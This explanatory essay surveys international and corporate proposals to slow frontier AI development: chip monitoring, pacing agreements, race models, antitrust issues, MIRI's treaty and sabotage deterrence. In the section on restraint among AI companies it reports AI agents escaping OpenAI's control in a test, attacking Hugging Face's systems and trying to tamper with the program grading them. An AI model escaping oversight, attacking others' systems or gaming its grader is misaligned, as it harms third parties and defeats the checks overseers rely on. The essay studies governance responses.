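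The same article points out that within a year of the American export controls, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was producing a type of advanced chip that the controls were meant to block. A monitoring system that relied on Western sales records would miss these chips. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips as they left SMIC's factories. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that no country could currently hide a factory able to make frontier chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Monitoring is therefore still possible, but it requires China's consent.

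### Falling costs and shrinking time

Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, which is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, a given number of chips can do more each year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). This is the cost of using a model, and the computing power needed to train one may fall at a different rate. If training needs fell as fast, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 7,700 next year and 600 the year after. If they fell threefold a year, the number of chips would reach 10,000, the size below which satellites begin to miss data centres, in about two years.

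Baker and colleagues concede that no monitoring system could keep a given AI capability out of reach forever. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by slowing chip production or by restricting research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests scanning the tasks that people give to AI systems for signs of such research, but users could disguise those tasks. Monitoring research would also be much more intrusive than counting chips.

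More computing power also leaves less time to respond to a breach. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development for three years while both keep adding chips. One is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. Most of its early progress would come from learning what the leader already knows, so its progress would slow as the gap closed. If it instead resumed work after two years, the added chips would let it catch up in less than six months, even though neither country's AI had improved during the pause.

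In the model, a country gains 0.7 from an undetected breach and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time, so the inspection condition requires a 32 percent chance of detection. As the time available for detection shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, and monitoring gets more expensive. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If the two have equal computing power from the start, the one behind can catch up in 4.4 months, and no affordable amount of monitoring is enough. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the timings are not forecasts. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, which is a good reason to develop monitoring methods before anyone needs them.

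## Restraint among competing AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had become good enough at building its own successors that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, and in July a group of AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

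Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach a similar understanding with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, and made slowing down depend on others.

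Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Many of their employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures. The letter did not ask for a pause, and its signatories disagreed about whether one would be wise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic.

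President Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax", according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a White House Accord on AI safety with the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He described it as "morally binding", but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that nobody can enforce it.

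In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the logarithm of this score falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A single number would be easier to negotiate than a list of dangerous abilities, but Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki did not specify a first limit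 or a date.

### The delays so far

Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training and slowed other work after the July incident. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

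Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both could be right, because a company that waits alone may lose much of its lead while its rivals keep advancing the frontier at nearly the same speed.

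Outsiders also have no way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates, and that it released new models in September and November on schedule. In October, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But it is small compared with the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

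### Early models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of this kind of competition, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then decides once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus care. The winner's level of care determines the risk of disaster.

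In a simple model of competition between AI teams, each team's skill lies between 0 and 1, and its care ranges from 0, where disaster is certain, to 1, where it is impossible. Each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's skill, the second-best team has nothing to lose by abandoning care, so the leader can take only as much care as its lead in skill without falling behind. With skills of 0.9 and 0.6, the leader takes 0.3 care and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Adding teams raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill.

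If nobody knows any team's skill, including its own, each team balances a better chance of winning against the risk of winning with an unsafe system. Solving the model for both cases gives these average risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, more rivals and more information both reduce safety. The exact figures assume that teams consider losing as bad as disaster, and teams that minded a rival's victory less would take more care. Each team also makes only one decision, so none can slow down on condition that the others do.

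### A race in which companies can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop that restriction and ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each company can choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed.

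There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the danger until safety knowledge has caught up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Before then, a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both gain when they advance together. Under "racing", both always go at full speed. Under "pacing", companies that are level advance only as fast as safety does, and a company that is ahead normally waits while the other races to catch up.

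#### What both companies would prefer

Take the simplest case, in which the danger above the safety level is a constant rate λ. Let g be 0.5, so that safety advances half as fast as AI can. Let a company's own progress add 10 percent a year to its profits and its rival's progress take away 6 percent, so that joint progress at full speed adds 4 percent. If both companies pace themselves, they advance at half speed, and their profits grow by 2 percent a year. Racing therefore brings two extra points of growth, at the price of a yearly risk of losing everything. In general, pacing pays both companies more when

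λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

With these numbers, the danger has to exceed 0.5 × 4 percent, or 2 percent a year. At just under 2 percent a year, both companies would rather race, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 18 percent.

#### What each company would do

Two companies that would both earn more by pacing may still race, because each chooses its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They find two cutoffs, and with a constant danger the lower one is the same 2 percent as in the joint comparison. Below it, either company can earn more by racing than it would under permanent pacing, whatever its rival does, so a promise to hold back would not last.

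The upper cutoff is (1 − g) × α, or 5 percent in this example. Suppose one company is ahead, exactly at the safety level, and knows that its rival will always race. Each year the leader holds back, it avoids a year of danger but ends up half a unit less capable, which costs it 5 percent of its later profits. The rival advances just as fast either way, so β does not matter. Above 5 percent, the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

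The next table gives the value of each course to one company, in years of its current profits, if it discounts the future at 12 percent a year.

| Yearly danger above the safety level | Racing | Pacing | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | 10 | Only racing |
| 3% | 9.1 | 10 | Either |
| 6% | 7.1 | 10 | Only pacing |

Between 2 and 5 percent, the companies face a coordination game like the one the Montreal Protocol's trade ban created. A failed attempt at restraint can cost little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then ends up in a race anyway. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Public statements like those of September could help companies in this range by changing what each expects of the others, but below 2 percent they would probably achieve nothing.

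#### Where the companies start

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the companies will not follow it from every starting point. If both are already far above the safety level, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, forgoing growth while the danger continues. In the example, two equally advanced companies would wait at most 2.1 years when the danger is 3 percent a year, and 5.7 years when it is 6 percent. If safety is further behind than that, they race. Companies that put off slowing down for long enough therefore lose the incentive to do it at all, which people can miss when they discuss long-run incentives.

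Faster safety research helps because companies then give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80 percent of AI's top speed, one cutoff would drop from 2 to 0.8 percent and the other from 5 to 2 percent.

Companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But both companies would usually do better to forgive a breach, which is the same weakness Barrett found in threats to abandon a climate treaty.

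Nobody knows which range real companies are in. Infobae reports that a safety leader at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. Spread over ten years, a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year, which in this example leaves racing as the only equilibrium. AI companies' profits may also depend on progress far more than the example assumes. If joint progress added 40 percent a year instead of 4, the danger would have to exceed 20 percent a year for pacing to be worthwhile. The model shows why self-interested companies might hold back, but on these figures they would probably do so only if the danger were very large and widely recognised.

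### Hidden models

A company's internal models are usually more capable than the ones it has released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that rivals see a model only after a fixed delay. A company can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed speed. If the agreed speed is half of full speed (g = 0.5), a year of undetected racing gives the company a lead worth half a year of full-speed work, and it can keep that lead even if the rival then races too.

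The longest delay that pacing can withstand depends on the danger. With the numbers above, the limit is about 3.9 years if the danger is 3 percent a year, 1.8 years at 2.5 percent, and only four months at 2.1 percent. Above 5 percent, pacing can withstand any delay, and below 2 percent it fails however short the delay. A four-month delay is realistic. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

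Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information reduces safety differs from this result because a team in their model uses what it knows about its rivals only once, to decide how much less careful it can be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can respond to a breach, so secrecy protects a company that cheats.

Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay, which is probably the best argument for Amodei's first step. OpenAI has promised to admit them too. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators all the access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators would also have to tell rivals, or a body the rivals trust, if a company was speeding up. The verification methods proposed for agreements between states could help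 with that.

The model assumes that only released AI systems can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the danger that a hidden system could cause one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Deals through a matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes an independent body that would find pairs of laboratories that could gain from sharing computing power, data or designs, and arrange voluntary deals between them. The body would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. Because each deal speeds up AI development, the fee should equal the extra harm that society can expect from the deal, a charge that economists call a Pigouvian tax.

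Suppose two laboratories are worth 100 each and a deal would raise their combined value by 20. Negotiating it themselves would cost 24, including legal work and mutual checking, so they don't make the deal. If the matchmaker can arrange it for a fee of 8, each laboratory gains 6 and the fee goes to safety research.

Kapelko builds on a model by Tan in which competition can make a company release an AI system even though the expected result, counting the risk of disaster, is a loss. Better safety research shrinks the range of conditions in which this happens. Kapelko proves that the range disappears in a finite time if several assumptions hold:

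- Laboratories keep making deals at or above some steady rate.
- The fee is lower than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one directly.
- The matchmaker can detect laboratories that go around it and exclude them, and they value future deals enough to mind.
- Money turns reliably into safety knowledge, and the research it pays for does little to make AI more capable.
- The company that comes second gets less than half of the market.

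The assumption about research is doubtful, because much safety work also improves capabilities. Kapelko accepts that if too much of the money ends up improving capabilities, more deals make the situation worse. The assumption about the fee may also fail when the danger is greatest. If the deal worth 20 adds 30 in expected harm, the correct fee is 30 and the laboratories will refuse the deal. That protects the public, but the fund receives nothing. A more productive deal would not help, because in Kapelko's equations the gain and the correct fee grow in the same proportion. The laboratories that do take part also move faster at first, so the plan depends on safety research overtaking them before anyone releases a dangerous system.

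### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing deal could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that an existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Within ten days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They say an agreed slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026).

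Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let rivals discuss the pace of development. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. OpenAI says it can work with Anthropic and Google on safety without a waiver, and Miller agrees that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is plausible for shared tests and incident reports, but it offers less reassurance about a shared limit on the pace of development, which restricts what customers can buy.

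In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves without an agreement, because each watches the other and responds. American courts generally allow rivals to match each other's behaviour if they have not agreed to do so. But companies in the middle range need some way to tell each other that they will hold back, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit cite such public statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

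A law that sets the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for one. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would stop companies from training or releasing models beyond certain capabilities until their safety measures had improved to match. According to Tech Trenches, it would also make each company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

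### Protection for the leading companies

A slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the new rules, and that Anthropic would benefit. It also questions the evaluators' independence, saying that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some members of Congress and smaller technology companies also worry that incumbents would benefit.

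The objection is strong against rules that apply to everyone but weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models. Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing lets the company behind race until it catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. Amodei instead promises a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice "commercial advantage". If every company slowed by the same proportion, the leaders would stay ahead for longer, much as the critics fear. A limit at a fixed level of capability would let smaller companies catch up, and an evaluator paid from a common levy would have less reason to please the company it was examining.

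Amodei has made some concessions that a cartel would be unlikely to offer. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

### Companies outside the deal

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, but there are more than two frontier developers, and any one of them can move the frontier. An outsider that is behind does not add to the danger until it overtakes the others, so the leaders have some time. According to WPXI, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the lead is nine months and the American companies slow to half speed, a Chinese developer continuing at full speed would catch up in 18 months. It would catch up sooner if it could copy the leaders' discoveries, as in Gan's model of a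 pause between two countries.

Eighteen months would be useful, since Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety. But eighteen months would not support a permanent slowdown. American law could bind domestic companies that refuse to join, and limits on chip exports could slow foreign ones, but a lasting arrangement would need an agreement between states.

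### Whether there is a race to win

Another objection is that AI has no finish line and rivals usually match an advance within months, so a company that slows down should lose little and need no agreement. This is a good criticism of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the first team takes the whole prize. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also has no finish line, companies still race when the danger is low, because each step forward raises their profits for as long as the market lasts.

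If a lead is worth as little as the objection claims, restraint becomes easier. Suppose a company's own progress adds 6 percent to its profits instead of 10, and its rival's progress takes away 2 percent instead of 6. Joint progress still adds 4 percent, so the lower cutoff stays at 2 percent, but the upper cutoff falls from 5 percent to 3. Companies would then stop racing at a lower level of danger. The case for a race is strongest if self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, a possibility not included in the model.

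### Harm that companies do not count

In the model, a disaster costs the companies only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would be more willing to slow down if they also counted some of the harm to society. In the earlier case, the danger is 1 percent a year and companies only race. If each company earns $10 billion a year, racing is worth $111 billion to each and pacing $100 billion, so racing brings the two companies about $22 billion more in total. If a disaster would cost other people more than about $290 billion, the expected harm outweighs that gain. Amodei's estimate of the damage from a hijacked internet, hundreds of billions of dollars, is around this level, and a loss of human control could cost far more.

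The companies also ignore some of the benefits that speed would bring to customers and patients, such as an earlier cure for a disease. These benefits could justify more risk than the calculation allows when the worst outcome is a damaging but limited accident, but they are a much weaker argument when that outcome would kill the people who were supposed to benefit.

Holding companies liable for the damage they cause would make them consider some of this harm in their decisions, and Amodei wants to keep that liability alongside regulation. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so even under full liability it would ignore most of the damage from the largest disasters.

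## A treaty to cap AI development

Companies can slow down together only while their foreign rivals stay behind, so several groups have drafted treaties that would bind governments. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early proposal for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025 and later revised. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want nobody to build it until developers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades.

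### Limits on training, chips and research

The superintelligence agreement measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training | 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
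| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Computing power or memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

The cap on training is low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Under the treaty, people could keep using such models but could not improve them much. The drafters set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a mistake might be irreversible.

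The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At half their top speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is meant to stop people from splitting a banned training run among many small clusters. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them to declared sites, where the owners could keep using them to run existing models. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need on-site written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and could use only techniques from an approved list.

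Better methods get more capability out of each computing operation, so the treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish research in the banned category, and officials would monitor research in a second, "controlled" category. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

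### Governing, joining and ending the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body under the Council would monitor chips and training and update the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt an amendment without their votes. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has an uncertain legal status, so the drafters suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

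The drafters don't expect governments to accept all this at once, and describe six stages by which they might get there:

1. The two powers issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
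5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Developers build it with safeguards in place.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

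The agreement has no expiry date. Governments might lift the limits once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI control problems and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. The drafters also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. Because the Council acts by consensus, either power could keep the cap in place after the other had decided it was safe to lift.

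### A treaty that pauses development after a failed audit

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less restrictive, conditional treaty. Once a developer passed a compute threshold, its model, information security and management would be audited. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A developer that satisfied the auditors could continue to any scale.

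Proposals for compute thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. Scholefield and colleagues list figures from 10²¹ operations, in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, to 10²⁵, which the campaign group PauseAI prefers. A threshold that is too low causes some unnecessary audits under the conditional treaty, but blocks useful models under a ban. Both treaties miss dangerous models if the threshold is too high.

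The accuracy of its audits limits how well the conditional treaty can work. Suppose 10 of 100 audited models are dangerous, and 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones fail the audit. The auditors would then stop eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, but let two dangerous models through. That error rate would be acceptable for most products, but not if a single uncontrolled system could be fatal. A cap would stop all 100 models, including the 90 safe ones.

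Real audits may be less accurate than this. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's results considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think tests can certify a model as safe. Passing a test for a dangerous ability also does not prove that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The treaty therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe. Under that rule, the conditional treaty would work much like a cap, because nobody can yet prove this for the most capable models.

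### What it would cost to leave

Most countries would gain little by staying out of the superintelligence agreement, because they can't make advanced chips. As members, they could buy chips and keep using today's AI. The ban on selling chips to non-members would give them the same kind of reason to join as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did.

The treaty could start with two powerful signatories, but it would soon need more. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. In that time, the two countries would have to bring in the places that control the chip supply, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

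The founders would have much less to fear from breaking the agreement. The United States designs most AI chips, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. Each could also use its seat on the Council to block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against it. In an IPS Journal commentary, a former official of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, points to the group's anti-bribery convention, under which a single objector cannot block a report on a country. On a council of two, the same rule would let the accuser decide alone, so it would work only if the Council had more members. Under the current draft, the only real penalty for either power would be the other's response.

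That response might come too late. A government planning to race would be unlikely to give a year's notice and hand over its chips when it could take over a monitored data centre. At the speed the drafters assume, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass the cap in less than three hours and perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The agreement gives a country five days to answer questions about a suspected breach, and in that time the site could perform about 40 times the permitted number of operations.

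The drafters considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this would sacrifice too much. They also mention switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would punish cheating quickly and without bloodshed, but a cheater might use its own first, to stop its rival from catching up.

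### Two powers and two beliefs about danger

Suppose two powers can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it wins and gains 40, while the other loses 40. If both race, each has an even chance of gaining or losing 40, which averages to 0. Any race may also end in a catastrophe, in which case neither wins and each loses 200. The table shows one power's expected score if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 20 percent.

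| What the powers do | Its expected result at 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +28 | −8 |
| Both race | −10 | −40 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −48 | −72 |

A government that believes the 5 percent figure does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so a treaty without penalties fails. If both governments believe it, they race and lose 10 each, although both would have been better off holding back.

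At 20 percent, a government that expects its rival to hold back will do the same. The agreement now holds without any penalty, because even the winner of a race expects to be worse off for having raced. But if either government suspects that the other is racing, it will race too, because it expects −40 from racing and −72 from holding back. The two governments therefore still need inspections to reassure each other that neither is racing.

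In general, if winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs C, a power will keep the agreement when its rival does only if

chance of catastrophe > W / (W + C)

Here the threshold is 40 ÷ 240, or about 17 percent. Both governments have to believe the danger is above this level. If one puts it at 20 percent and the other at 5, the second will race, and the first, knowing this, will race as well. A penalty of 30 would deter the sceptical government, provided it could not escape the penalty by winning.

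The drafters think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. In this example, it is enough only if governments count a catastrophe as at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people would say extinction is far worse than that, but a government might not, or it might not believe the 10 percent estimate. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits governments that already see the threat, but the others would first need evidence, which might come from an accident.

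### Sabotage in place of penalties

If no court or trade penalty can restrain a great power, its rivals might threaten to sabotage its AI project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on this threat and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance would disable the rival's project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if not. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance, even without a treaty.

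The threat works only if the rival would carry it out. Suppose that an attack is sure to stop the project but has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 300, for an expected loss of 30. A state that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent would lose 40 by joining the race, so it attacks. A state that puts it at 5 percent would lose only 10, so it races. If that second state were too far behind to race, it would lose 48 by not attacking, so it would attack. Sabotage is therefore a more believable threat from states that fear AI or cannot keep up. The threat is also believable only if the attack is likely to succeed. If it worked only half the time, even the more fearful state would race, because it would expect to lose 50 by attacking and 40 by racing.

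The main criticism of relying on sabotage is that a state cannot tell when to attack. Training a dangerous system may look like ordinary data centre work from outside, so a state might bomb a harmless site or wait too long. A mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Agreed limits and inspections would make mistakes less likely, but those are the main contents of a treaty, so sabotage works better alongside a treaty than in place of one.

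Under the superintelligence agreement, a member could attack only if it had credible evidence and, except in an emergency, had tried other measures first. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

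The drafters see an advantage in gathering chips in a few known places, where they are easier to disable. Governments are therefore right to fear that others might use a register of data centres as a list of targets. The drafters cite Stuxnet, the computer program that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents for such attacks. Neither precedent is encouraging, because Iran went on to enrich uranium far beyond its earlier levels after Stuxnet, and inspectors lost track of that uranium after the air strikes. An attack on data centres could likewise leave outsiders knowing less about the chips that survived.

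### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The UN Security Council met in September 2026 to discuss whether AI threatens human existence. A commentator in IPS Journal complains that the Council heard only from the heads of technology companies and Yoshua Bengio, apart from the member states. Many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand."

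Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. The agency would set standards and coordinate a response when a system crossed a dangerous threshold. More than 30 political leaders have called for an international agency. The Finnish and Norwegian plan is closer to the conditional treaty than to a cap. A check before release may come too late, because the developer has already trained the model and may be using it internally. July's escape at OpenAI involved an unreleased model.

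The United States and China have moved more slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI between them. He argues for a new détente like the one that followed the most dangerous years of the nuclear arms race. The two governments agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and according to IPS Journal, they are reportedly working on an emergency mechanism for AI. Such a mechanism would belong to the second of the drafters' six stages and would not limit how much computing power either country used for training.

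### The case against a cap

A cap would delay or prevent many of the benefits of better AI, for example in medicine. The drafters acknowledge this but point out that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, from the cap. These exemptions would not preserve the benefits of more capable general-purpose models.

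How long a halt is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 100 years, and a catastrophe would forfeit them all. A halt that cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 would save five years' worth of benefits on average, so it should last no more than five years. A halt lasting decades makes sense only if it reduces the risk by much more, or if one also counts the lives lost in a catastrophe and the generations who would never be born. The drafters count these, which makes their case for a long halt strong if they are right about the danger.

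Critics also worry that a cap would concentrate power, since governments would track chips, inspect private companies and question researchers. The drafters reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest keeping officials' powers narrow and their work transparent. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear the companies more than the state, but it does less to reassure the roughly 190 countries that would have no vote on the Council.

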